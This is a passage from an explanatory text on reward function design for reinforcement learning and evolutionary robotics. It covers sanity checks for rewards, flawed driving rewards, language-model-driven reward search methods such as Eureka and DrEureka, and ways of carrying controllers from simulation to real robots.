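Ranking behaviours by hand needs no training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses Kendall's correlation to measure how closely a person's ranking agrees with the reward function's. With no ties, this is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

In their driving example, a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes averages 4, so it ranks above the parked car, but a person would probably prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the result is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A designer should look at the pairs as well as the number, because the single disagreement here concerns a 10% chance of a crash.

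In a test, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the hunger and thirst world. They picked the one that trained better 65% of the time without this number and 93% of the time with it. The ranking they worked from came from the task measure itself, so the number gave them accurate information that a designer may not have.

The 2026 study used a person's judgements instead. Participants tuned eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, and both groups could see the totals for pairs of recorded landings. The six who also saw the correlation produced functions with an average success rate of 63%, compared with 20% for the five who did not. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny, and the smaller group's figures would fit one participant who succeeded completely and four who failed completely.

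This check runs no search, so it cannot favour one algorithm, but it also cannot show whether a function trains well. It covers only the recorded behaviours, so the recordings should include failures and robots that do nothing. Few designers seem to use it. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, of whom 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error and 18 had judged it by watching trained agents, but only two had scored example behaviours.

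### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues compiled eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning of a possible fault.

| Check | What counts as failing |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The function rewards a way of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, with no argument that this is safe |
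| Order of preference | People agree that one drive is better, but the other scores higher |
| Tolerance of risk | The function favours driving at a crash rate that people would reject |
| Loopholes | Trained cars repeat an unwanted behaviour that earns reward |
| Missing outcomes | No term covers something that matters, such as the passengers' comfort |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome, such as a collision and the repair bill |
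| Trial and error | The designer tuned the function to improve the learner's results |
| Incomplete description | The publication leaves out the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an episode |

The reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, shows how to check the order of preference. At each step it is

$$R = d + 0.05\,v - 0.00002\,c - 2\,(s + o),$$

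where $d$ is the change in distance covered in metres, $v$ the change in speed in km/h, $c$ the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s$ and $o$ the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement and the other lane. Knox and colleagues compared three drives on a route of 1 kilometre, assuming a speed of 60 km/h.

| Term | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
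| Distance | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Speed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

The crash scores 501 points more than staying parked. Total damage to the car lowers the score by only as much as driving 0.02 millimetres less. A penalty of just over 501 points would make staying parked score higher than a guaranteed crash, but it would still favour reckless driving. If the car crashed once per 1,000 safe trips, the penalty would have to be about a million points for driving to score no more on average than staying parked.

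The researchers could estimate these totals for nine of the publications, and in seven the crash scored higher than the parked car. One of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety does not apply. The other two functions ranked the three drives correctly but still rewarded very risky driving. One, for crossing junctions, gave 1 point for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per time step, so driving scores higher than staying parked even if the car crashes on nearly one trip in six. With the strictest of the nine, driving scores higher until the car crashes about once per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

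A designer might defend a small penalty by arguing that a large one would teach an unskilled learner not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better controller, or raising a small penalty to its true value as the driving improves. With either method, the final function reflects how much risk is acceptable.

At least 13 of the 19 publications used shaping. None of the eight shaping publications examined closely separated the shaping terms from the reward for the task. Of ten publications studied in detail, only one fully described the learning problem. For eight publications, the researchers explained in correspondence how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

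### When overfitting does no harm

A designer who wants only one working controller could object that none of this matters. *MLREF* (2026), a method for designing rewards with language models, states the problem much as Singh and colleagues did, judging a reward function only by how well its controller does on the task measure. By that standard, a reward function can be good even if it works with only one algorithm. If the finished controller succeeds in 180 of 200 fresh trials, it makes no difference to its user that another algorithm would have failed with the same reward.

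The objection holds under four conditions:

- The designer tests the finished controller in fresh trials that played no part in choosing it. Picking the best of many controllers exaggerates its success just as picking the best of many functions does.
- The task measure includes everything that matters, such as smooth movement or the risk of a crash.
- The trials match the conditions in which the robot will work.
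- Nobody uses the function again, whether to train for longer, to continue learning on the robot, to train another robot or to compare algorithms.

The last condition often fails. Of the 24 practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed, 15 had started their latest design from a reward function someone else had written.

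## Letting a program revise the reward function

A program can do the trial and error that designers usually do by hand. It generates a reward function, trains a controller with it, measures the controller on the task and uses the result to choose the next function. Singh and colleagues automated only the testing, by trying all 3,240 candidates in their hunger and thirst world. Later programs choose which candidates to try, and many now use a language model to write them. In all the experiments below, reinforcement learning trains the controllers, and evolution, where it is used, acts on the reward functions.

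### Evolved formulas and evolved weights

Genetic programming evolves small programs by mutating them and splicing parts of one into another. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) applied it to reward functions for the hunger and thirst world. Each candidate was a formula that computed a reward from variables such as hunger and thirst. An agent learned from that reward, and the formula's fitness was how often the agent avoided hunger, averaged over different positions of the food and water.

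In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, a short account of the same work, Niekum (2010) reports that the evolved formulas beat the best of the 3,240 candidates, because evolution was not limited to a fixed grid of values. Adding four irrelevant random numbers to the inputs slowed the search only a little. But the gains were modest. In his notes on the longer paper, the bibliographer W. Langdon calls them slight in unchanging environments and larger when the environment changed or the agents had short lives.

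In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Faust, Francis and Mehta kept the terms of MuJoCo's standard rewards and searched only for their weights. Their program trained up to 1,000 agents per search, 100 at a time, and used the finished runs to choose the next weights. With SAC, the humanoid scored 489% higher on distance than when they tuned the learning algorithm's settings instead. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018) describes an earlier version for robot navigation, which first tuned the reward against the task's true objective and then tuned the neural networks.

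The best weights depended on the learning algorithm. The table shows those found when the task measure was distance.

| Term | Humanoid, SAC | Humanoid, PPO | Walker, SAC | Walker, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Motor cost | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Impact cost | 0.34 | 0.84 | none | none |
| Survival bonus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

The walker's reward weighted motor cost about twice as heavily as speed with SAC and a fifteenth as heavily with PPO. Part of the difference may be due to chance, since many sets of weights could work about equally well and the table shows only the best set from each search.

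A search over rewards can have its own bootstrap problem. In another task, the humanoid had to stand up to a height of about 1.4 metres, and few agents managed it. Many stopped at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, and a pass/fail measure would have scored all of these as failures. Faust and colleagues therefore selected rewards by the height reached. Agents selected this way rose steadily to just above kneeling, while those selected by the benchmark's standard reward stood up fully but then repeatedly fell and got up again.

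A search can also be limited to helper terms that cannot change which controller is best. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes work by Elfwing and others that evolved the weights of potential-based terms, which have this property.

### One round of Eureka

Tuning weights cannot add a term that the designer left out. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, removed this limit by having the language model GPT-4 write each reward function as Python code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records one round of the method on a task where a robot arm has to press a button:

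1. The program gives the language model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without the reward that comes with it.
2. The model writes eight different reward functions.
3. The program checks that each one runs and returns usable numbers. All eight pass.
4. It trains one controller with each reward, using PPO for a million time steps.
5. It measures how often each controller presses the button. Reward A gives the best controller, with 89% success, and reward H the worst, with 0%.
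6. It keeps A, discards the other seven, and sends the model A's score and a record of how A's components, such as reaching, pressing and centring, changed during training.
7. The model uses this feedback to revise A, and the next round begins.

The record in step 6 can show why a reward failed. A component that stays near zero throughout training gives the learner no useful signal, as happened with the gathering term in the walking swarm.

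For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, for a total of 400 training runs. Across 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by the benchmarks' designers 83% of the time, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The comparison favoured the human rewards by using PPO settings tuned for them. But Eureka could select from hundreds of candidates by their measured results, and how many versions of each reward the designers tried is unknown.

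Eureka did better with two rounds of 16 candidates than with a single round of 32, so feedback between rounds improved the results for the same number of candidates. Without the record of reward components, its average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. It did best when it started from a human-written reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them.

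### Six methods compared

Eureka has had many successors, each tested with its own tasks, language model and training code. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic built the benchmark BIRD, introduced in *A Bird's-Eye View*, to run such methods from shared code. In October 2026 they reported a comparison of six:

| Method | How it searches |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best reward from each round |
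| REvolve | Evolves several separate populations of rewards |
| RF-Agent | Explores a tree of revisions and can return to earlier branches |
| R* | Moves components between rewards and refits their numbers |
| CARD | Writes one reward per round and trains with it only if it ranks recorded successes above failures |
| RDA | Asks a model that reads images to judge video frames, without using the task score |

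Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. Each search trained 40 controllers, eight in each of five rounds, except CARD, which trained four. The 21 tasks came from four collections: Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects; MuJoCo; Assistax, where a robot cares for a person; and HumanoidBench, where a humanoid walks and crawls.

REvolve was the strongest method in every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. None of the others consistently outperformed another by more than the uncertainty in the results. CARD did worse, but by less than one would expect from its much smaller budget.

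The researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, across nine tasks with five seeds each. Only four clearly helped:

| Choice | Effect on the search |
|---|---|
| Peak checkpoint | Tests the controller from the moment in training when it earned the most under its own reward |
| Summarised feedback | Gives the language model a summary of the results |
| Task success as fitness | Selects rewards by how often the controller succeeds |
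| Four-turn history | Includes four turns of earlier exchanges in the prompt |

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, we would still expect about one to show a clear benefit by chance with 95% confidence intervals (30 × 2.5% = 0.75). Four showed one, which is more than expected, but one of those four may be due to chance.

The choices with no clear benefit included reward-writing tips, the simulator's source code and feedback on each component. Ma and colleagues had found that component feedback mattered a lot, but they used an older language model and different tasks, so results from one study may not carry over to the other.

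Later rounds also brought smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and revisions mainly retuned the coefficients instead of changing the structure. They measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, on a scale where 0 means both favour the same controllers and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On Meta-World, three of the four methods measured stayed at about 0.2 and the other at about 0.3. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because a reward's structure could change while its distance from the benchmark's reward stayed the same.

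Feedback was still useful on hard tasks. With 16 candidate reward functions on Meta-World, Eureka did about as well on seven of the ten tasks whether it generated them in one round or several. On the other three, including picking up and placing an object, a single round did worst.

### A simple recipe

Starting from RDA, the BIRD researchers tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped when one beat RDA by 0.21 on a success scale from 0 to 1. This recipe, ERA-U, made five additions:

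- The language model describes its design before writing the code.
- The program tests the peak checkpoint.
- The judge gives a continuous score, twice.
- The judge sees the robot's numerical state as well as the video.
- A new reward replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

A second recipe, ERA-S, is identical except that it selects candidates by the benchmark's own reward instead of the judge's score.

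The researchers chose the best of 24 configurations using four tasks, so the winner may have won partly by chance, and the other tasks provide better evidence. ERA-S and ERA-U ranked first and second overall, and still did when the researchers excluded every task used during development. Of the 20 tasks that separated the methods, ERA-S had the highest average on nine, ERA-U on three, and older methods on seven, while ERA-S and ERA-U tied on the remaining one. The paper is inconsistent about whether ERA-U also beat REvolve.

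The benefit of each addition is less certain. The previous configuration led RDA by only 0.01. The final step added the peak checkpoint, but it also turned off early stopping and roughly tripled the training, so the increase to 0.21 cannot be credited to the checkpoint alone.

### Other ways to spend the trials

Full training is the main cost of these searches. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, reduced it by testing rewards cheaply first, for a robot that has to cross a crowd. Their search improves eight candidates in three stages:

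1. The program checks each reward against ten recorded trips in each of 100 scenes. A good reward should rank successful trips above unfinished ones that made progress, and those above collisions. This needs no training, so the language model can revise the rewards over ten generations in minutes.
2. The program trains a small controller with each reward for 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the rewards using the results. This happens 16 times.
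3. The program trains full controllers for ten million steps, in three rounds. With eight candidates, that makes 24 full training runs.

The table shows results in crowds where people could change direction unexpectedly. All four rewards were used to train the same kind of controller, and the intrusion score measures the share of time the robot spent in a person's predicted path.

| Reward | Success | Collision | Timeout | Intrusion (lower is better) |
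|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% | 4.2 |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 7.3 |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 2.5% | 7.2 |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 7.7 |

EvoNav's robot reached its goal most often and collided least, but it intruded on people's paths nearly twice as much as the robot with the hand-written reward. The first-stage ranking rule did not include intrusion. A designer who wants to discourage a robot from cutting in front of people would need to include intrusion in the score used for selection.

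Most of the improvement came before full training. Success was 90.1% after the first stage, 92.9% after the second and 93.2% after the third, but the last gain is within the uncertainty. Full training reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, though timeouts rose. Zhao and colleagues assume that rewards that do well in tests that use little compute also do well in full training. As evidence, they report similar score distributions across the stages, but candidates can rank differently in two stages even when the distributions are similar.

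*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses its whole budget for full training and gives the language model three different sets of instructions. As the Explorer, the model writes unusual rewards. As the Guardian, it makes cautious repairs to the best reward, and as the Evolver, it combines two good ones. A pool keeps the five best rewards found so far. Each round has 16 candidates. In the second round, 12 come from the Explorer and two from each of the other roles. By the fifth, none come from the Explorer and eight come from each of the others.

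This method had the best average result on all 14 of its test tasks. For six of them, Chang and colleagues report a normalised score, where 0 is the result of training with a sparse task reward and 1 is the result with the human reward. R2E scored 8.1 on one task, opening a cabinet, because the human reward did so poorly there, and this raises the average a lot. The last column is recalculated from the published task results.

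| Method | All six tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Human reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

(The task results give REvolve an average of 1.97 on all six, not the printed 1.85.)

R2E still leads without the cabinet, but by less. Its lead also depends on settings that Chang and colleagues tested on some of the same tasks. Its score on the four-legged ant fell from 7.26 to 6.58, about the same as Eureka's, when the mix of roles stayed fixed, and to 3.84 when the pool held 16 rewards instead of five. The BIRD researchers found that varying the number of candidates per round made little difference to Eureka, so such schedules need testing on new tasks.

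### What people saw in the videos

All these comparisons depend on the score being a good measure of how well a controller performs the task. Two of the BIRD researchers checked this by watching 257 video clips of trained controllers, without knowing which method had produced each controller. They rated how fully the robot had completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

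| Collection | Clips | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations have different causes. On Assistax, the raters were too generous because the video often did not show whether the tool was touching the person. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark's own reward was too high because it combines posture, forward speed and low effort but has no term for how the legs should move.

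Nine of the 67 learned humanoid controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two controllers by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned similar rewards, so the reward function was at fault, not only the learning algorithm.

A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch also scored well on the Assistax benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The robot scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for human preferences, which could have exposed the problem, but the search did not select for that reward.

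The exact correlations are uncertain because only two people, both study authors, rated the clips. On clips that both rated, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The finding about the humanoids is firmer, since 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were at the bottom of the scale.

Replacing the benchmark score with a model that watches videos would not solve the problem. On high-scoring clips, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Such ratings are least reliable when the search has to choose between good controllers.

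### Whether automation makes rewards more principled

In the button-press run, the program kept reward A because its controller succeeded 89% of the time. That justification is ad hoc, however many candidates the program tried. ERA-U asks the language model to explain its design before the trial, which produces an explanation that a designer could check. For example, if the model writes that a helper term is potential-based, the designer can check this in the code. But the program selects by score, so it would keep a successful reward even if the explanation were wrong.

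Automation does make the trials easier to inspect, because a program can save every candidate, including the rejected ones, with its prompt and score. The BIRD paper lists all 24 configurations tried for its recipe, including those that did worse than RDA. A record like this shows how many attempts the final version was chosen from.

That number matters because the more rewards a search tries, the more luck is likely to inflate the best score. With the success rates in the earlier example and one controller per reward, the best of 40 equally good rewards would appear to succeed almost every time, although its true rate was 60%. Ma and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both retrained their final rewards with five seeds, which removes this bias from the reported results, but the search can still build on a lucky reward along the way.

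When a program revises the reward function, the designer's judgement goes into the score used to choose among rewards instead of the reward itself. Ma and colleagues showed this with a running humanoid, where a person supplemented the speed-based score by describing what was wrong with each version. Most of the 20 people who compared the results preferred the robot trained with this feedback, although it ran a little slower. The speed-based score had left out something they cared about, and more rounds of search would not have added it.

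Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object that Eureka still needs a person to define this score. In their method, a language model derives the performance measures from a written description of the system and its goal. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better, but the average candidate failed, so they needed several runs to find a good one. The method still relies on the designer's judgement in the description, which can also be wrong. The BIRD researchers found inaccurate task descriptions in their own study, as well as camera angles that hid the result from the judge.

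The rewards found by these searches may not suit evolved controllers, just as PyBullet's survival bonus did not. A designer would therefore have to repeat the search, with a full evolutionary run for each candidate reward.

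## Justifying an objective beyond the training environment

A designer who has tuned a fitness function in one arena may want to make claims about other arenas. Suppose the lamp robot evolved in an open arena, scored by how close it finished to the lamp. The designer could make three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | For the lamp robot | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The controller works elsewhere | This robot also finds lamps in furnished rooms | Trials of the unchanged controller in a sample of the rooms where it will work |
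| The objective will produce good controllers if evolution runs again elsewhere | Final closeness will also evolve lamp-finders in furnished rooms | New runs from scratch in several rooms, with several seeds in each |
| The objective ranks behaviours correctly everywhere | Ending nearer the lamp is always better | An argument that covers every room and every behaviour, and a search for counterexamples |

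Each claim can be true when the others are false. A robot that bounces off obstacles may find lamps in furnished rooms, even though scoring it by closeness to the lamp is deceptive there. Awarding one point for reaching the lamp ranks finished controllers correctly in any room, but evolution may never make any initial progress with that score. No number of successful trials can prove that an objective is right everywhere, but a single counterexample can refute that claim. In the study by Booth and colleagues, simple arithmetic was enough to show that one participant's reward favoured staying hungry beside the water.

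Montes-Gonzalez's 2026 experiment on signalling robots tested two of these claims with the same score. The beacon pair that evolved in the small arena scored about 0.46 in the larger one, roughly twice as much as the beacon pair that evolved in the larger arena. With only one run each, the difference could be due to chance.

### Why a tuned function may fail elsewhere

Tuned weights can depend on features of the training arena. Suppose a puck collector earns 1 point per delivered puck and loses 0.02 points per metre driven, a penalty the designer kept because it stopped robots from wandering. In the training arena, each delivery takes a 10-metre round trip and earns a net 0.8 points. In a warehouse where the round trip is 60 metres, each delivery loses a net 0.2 points, so the highest-scoring controller stays in the nest.

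Suppose the designer had derived the 0.02 from the cost of electricity and wear, relative to the value of a puck. Staying in the nest would then be the right decision in the warehouse. Someone who knows where the number came from can tell whether to keep it.

A designer working by trial and error can retune the penalty in the warehouse if the fault is easy to see, as it is when no robot moves. With trips of 45 metres, however, each delivery still earns 0.1 points, so evolution may produce a few slow collectors, and the designer may blame the algorithm rather than the penalty.

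A 2001 study of simple obstacle avoidance varied the fitness function for robots navigating an open environment. Both the number of terms and the way each was expressed affected how evolution converged, but performance in an unknown environment depended greatly on how the terms were expressed. This supports choosing the form of each term carefully, though it does not show that a form with a theoretical justification transfers better than one found by trial and error.

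The simulator may also enforce a constraint that the designer never wrote into the objective. If simulated wheels cannot slip, the objective needs no term to discourage violent acceleration. On a real floor, the same objective may reward a robot for spinning its wheels. The designer could add a penalty or simulate the slipping, but only after noticing that the constraint is missing.

Unexplained terms also make studies hard to compare. Reporting a shared task measure, such as distance walked, partly solves this. It shows whose robots walked further, whatever the fitness functions contained, but not whether the algorithm or the extra terms explain the difference. Knowing why a term was included also helps later researchers decide whether to keep it. For example, Mania and colleagues dropped MuJoCo's survival bonus during training because of the purpose they suspected it served.

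### Generated rewards on real robots

The drop in performance when a controller moves from a simulator to a real robot is called the reality gap. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, tested whether rewards written by a language model could cross it. They extended Eureka in four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes and revises reward functions as before, but the prompt also asks for safe behaviour, such as stable and smooth movement.
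2. The program takes the best controller and changes one physical property of the simulator at a time, such as friction. It records the lowest and highest values at which the controller still works.
3. The language model chooses which properties to vary during training, and how widely, within those limits. It does this 16 times.
4. PPO trains new controllers with the same reward while the simulator draws its physics at random from the chosen ranges. This technique is called domain randomisation.

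In the main test, a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, had to walk at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track. The table gives average results on the real robot.

| Reward | Physics during training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Eureka | Fixed | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka | Fixed | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Ranges designed by people | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | The full limits from step 2 | 1.43 | 4.33 |
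| DrEureka | Random ranges within those limits | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by the language model within those limits | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by the language model without the limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Designed by people | Ranges designed by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |

Neither controller in the first two rows trained with varied physics, so comparing them shows what the reward contributed. Ma and colleagues explain that a simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search guided by that score favours rewards without safety terms. Asking for safety was enough to make the real robot walk. The comparison would be stronger with several rewards of each kind.

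The controllers in the next five rows were trained with the same reward function, yet average speeds range from 0.09 to 1.66 metres per second. In the worst case, the researchers scored 15 of the 16 controllers as zero because they moved jerkily and dangerously, many of them triggering the motors' protective cut-off. Anyone claiming that a reward "works" therefore has to specify the training environments as well as the robot.

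The language model gave reasons for its ranges before any controller was trained with them. It chose the lower half of the range for bounciness because the task did not involve bouncing, and small changes in gravity to represent gentle slopes. These choices are principled in the sense used here. Controllers trained with random ranges were much slower, which suggests that the model's choices helped, although this comparison does not test each reason separately.

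The comparison with the human design is less clear-cut. The best of the 16 controllers reached 1.83 metres per second, but the researchers could identify it only by testing all 16 on the real robot, so the average of 1.66 is the fairer figure. The human reward also came from a system that trains a robot to walk at many speeds. In a second task, a robot hand had to rotate a cube for 20 seconds. DrEureka's controllers turned it further on average than the human design's (4.67 radians against 3.24) but held it for only 16.3 seconds on average, while the human design's held it for the full 20.

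The researchers then trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward to copy. Their simulator could not reproduce the ball's softness and bounce. In the laboratory, with the robot loosely strapped to a support, the controllers still kept it on the real ball for an average of 15.4 seconds, compared with 10.7 seconds in simulation. The simulated figure was probably lower because the simulator kept changing the physics and pushing the robot.

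All of these results concern controllers that moved from a simulator to the robot it represented. They provide little evidence of whether the reward would work for a different robot. The 2025 humanoid study by Seo and colleagues comes closer, since its short list of reward terms produced walking controllers for two robots.

### Testing the controller instead

One objection to justifying an objective beyond the training environment is that a designer can test the finished controller directly, so the effort would be better spent on varied training conditions and realistic tests.

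Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, gives the best support for this position. A Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, remember which side it was on, and turn that way at a T-junction. The simple fitness function added the distance driven in centimetres to a bonus of 100 for turning the right way, and averaged this over ten trials. Jakobi offered no derivation for the 100 and put his effort into the simulator instead.

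Jakobi divided the simulator's contents into two parts. The "base set" contained the interactions that the robot needed for the task, such as how its sensors respond to a straight wall, and he modelled these roughly on the real Khepera. The "implementation aspects" were everything he made up to complete the simulation. For example, he didn't build a T-junction. At the end of the first corridor, the program turned the robot by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second corridor. The wall behind it was therefore wrong, so he made the sensor readings from that part of the wall unreliable.

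He varied both parts from one trial to the next, but for different reasons:

- He varied the base set slightly, for instance by adding up to 1 centimetre per second to a wheel's speed or subtracting as much, so that controllers had to tolerate errors in the model.
- He varied the implementation aspects so much that a controller relying on them would fail in some trials.

Jakobi varied the length of the first corridor between 40 and 60 centimetres, along with the width, the starting angle and the side with the light. If the length had always been 50 centimetres, a controller could have learned to turn after a fixed time without sensing the junction.

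The variation has to occur between trials. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and others added the same excessive noise to every trial. Some controllers evolved to use the noise, scored well in simulation, and failed on the real robot.

Jakobi transferred one evolved network to a real Khepera and ran it 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 centimetres wide. The robot turned the right way every time. The narrowest corridor was narrower than any in the simulation, where the minimum width was 13 centimetres. The evolutionary run took about four hours, whereas the same number of trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months.

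If the trials were independent, 60 successes out of 60 give 95% confidence that the failure rate under those conditions is below 5%. This is good evidence that the controller works in real mazes of that kind, but not that the same fitness function would evolve a good controller for another maze.

Controllers evolved on a real robot still need varied training conditions. Researchers at Sussex University evolved controllers on a camera-equipped robot that had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square. The best controllers were about 80% reliable under suitable lighting, but failed if someone opened the blinds. The training environment was a real room, so the failure came from too little variation rather than from a simulator.

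For his second experiment, Jakobi built a simple simulation of this task. A camera pixel pointing at a black wall returned a brightness between 0 and 13, and one pointing at a white shape returned 14 or 15. A pixel pointing at the floor or ceiling could return anything from 0 to 15, so controllers could not rely on its value. The evolved controllers were very robust on the real robot, even under lamps that flashed at different rates.

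### Adding transfer to the objective

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux argued that the controllers with the highest simulated fitness often exploit whatever the simulator models badly. Their method therefore selects controllers on two objectives, simulated fitness and "transferability", meaning how closely a controller's behaviour on the real robot matches its behaviour in simulation.

Testing every controller on the robot would take too long, so the method of Koos and colleagues tests a few, measures the mismatch between simulation and reality, and uses these results to predict the mismatch for the rest. If one walker covers 12 metres in simulation but falls over in reality, while another covers 8 metres in both, the first has the higher simulated fitness. A multi-objective search still keeps the second because its simulated and real behaviour match better. The method found controllers that worked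 in reality for a small wheeled robot and a four-legged walker, with only about ten tests on each physical robot.

In Doncieux and Mouret's terms, transferability is a goal refiner, because a fast gait that works only in simulation no longer counts as a good solution. It is also a general principle that does not describe how to walk. A designer can justify it in advance for any simulated robot that has to work in reality, but must still choose which aspects of behaviour to compare when measuring the mismatch between simulation and reality.

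*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* combined this approach with a form of novelty search. It evolved several hundred simple gaits at once for a six-legged robot, each taking the robot in a different direction, without a separate fitness function for each direction. A few dozen short experiments on the robot were enough to find a set of controllers that could take it to every point within its range.

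### The limits of direct tests

These methods give strong reason to test controllers directly, but they move part of the designer's judgement from the score to the training conditions. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, agree that varied conditions are needed to cross the reality gap, but note that designers lack methods for choosing how much to vary them. Jakobi faced the same problem, since too little variation leaves the controller dependent on the simulator, while too much may prevent evolution from finding any reliable controller.

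Direct tests are also poor at ruling out rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a designer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The tests can also be dangerous, as DrEureka's failed controllers showed. Inspecting the objective can sometimes reveal such a problem with much less effort. For example, a designer can see that CARLA's reward barely penalised collisions by reading the reward function, without crashing a car.

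How much justification a designer needs therefore depends partly on how much harm a failure would do. Sixty trials may be plenty when failure means a toy robot turns the wrong way in a maze, but the designer of a car's controller still needs to check how the objective scores a crash, even after thousands of trials.

### When the best reward depends on the learner

Another objection is that searching for the best reward is misguided because no single reward could be best everywhere. Singh and colleagues account for this by defining an optimal reward relative to a particular agent, task measure and set of environments. Their thirst penalty, for example, helped only because thirst prevented the agent from eating.

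Their second experiment rewarded actions that at first achieved nothing. An agent lived on the same 6-by-6 grid, now with a box in each of two randomly chosen corners. When the agent opened a box, it stayed half-open for one step, during which the agent could eat the food inside. Any uneaten food then escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing again at each step. The task measure was the number of meals.

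In one condition, closed boxes contained food throughout the agent's life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food until halfway through. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, and this one did best in the second condition:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Not hungry, both boxes open | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, one box open | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 |
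| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 |

The reward in the third row made opening a box slightly better than doing anything else while hungry, so the agent learned to open boxes during the first 10,000 steps, before this could produce a meal. When food appeared, the agent immediately began eating at nearly its full rate. An agent with the best reward based only on hunger still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

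Rewarding the agent for opening empty boxes is good for training because the boxes will later contain food. The reward would be a bad statement of the task, since nobody wants empty boxes opened for their own sake. It would also waste the agent's time in a world where food grew on the ground.

The experiments give less direct evidence about dependence on the learner, because all the agents used Q-learning. But one result from the hunger and thirst world suggests how this dependence can arise. Rewards that gave a positive number for not being hungry and zero for everything else did very poorly. Rewards that could also give a negative number for hunger did much better, even without a term for thirst.

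Singh and colleagues suggest that the negative rewards encouraged exploration. The agent began with value estimates close to zero for every action. If it received −0.05 when hungry, its estimates for actions it had tried soon fell below zero, so untried actions had higher estimates. If it received zero when hungry, its estimates for tried and untried actions stayed about the same until it found food.

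Standard evolution would gain nothing from this change. Suppose an agent lives for $T$ steps and is not hungry for $N$ of them. If it earns $a$ on those steps and $b$ on the others, its total is

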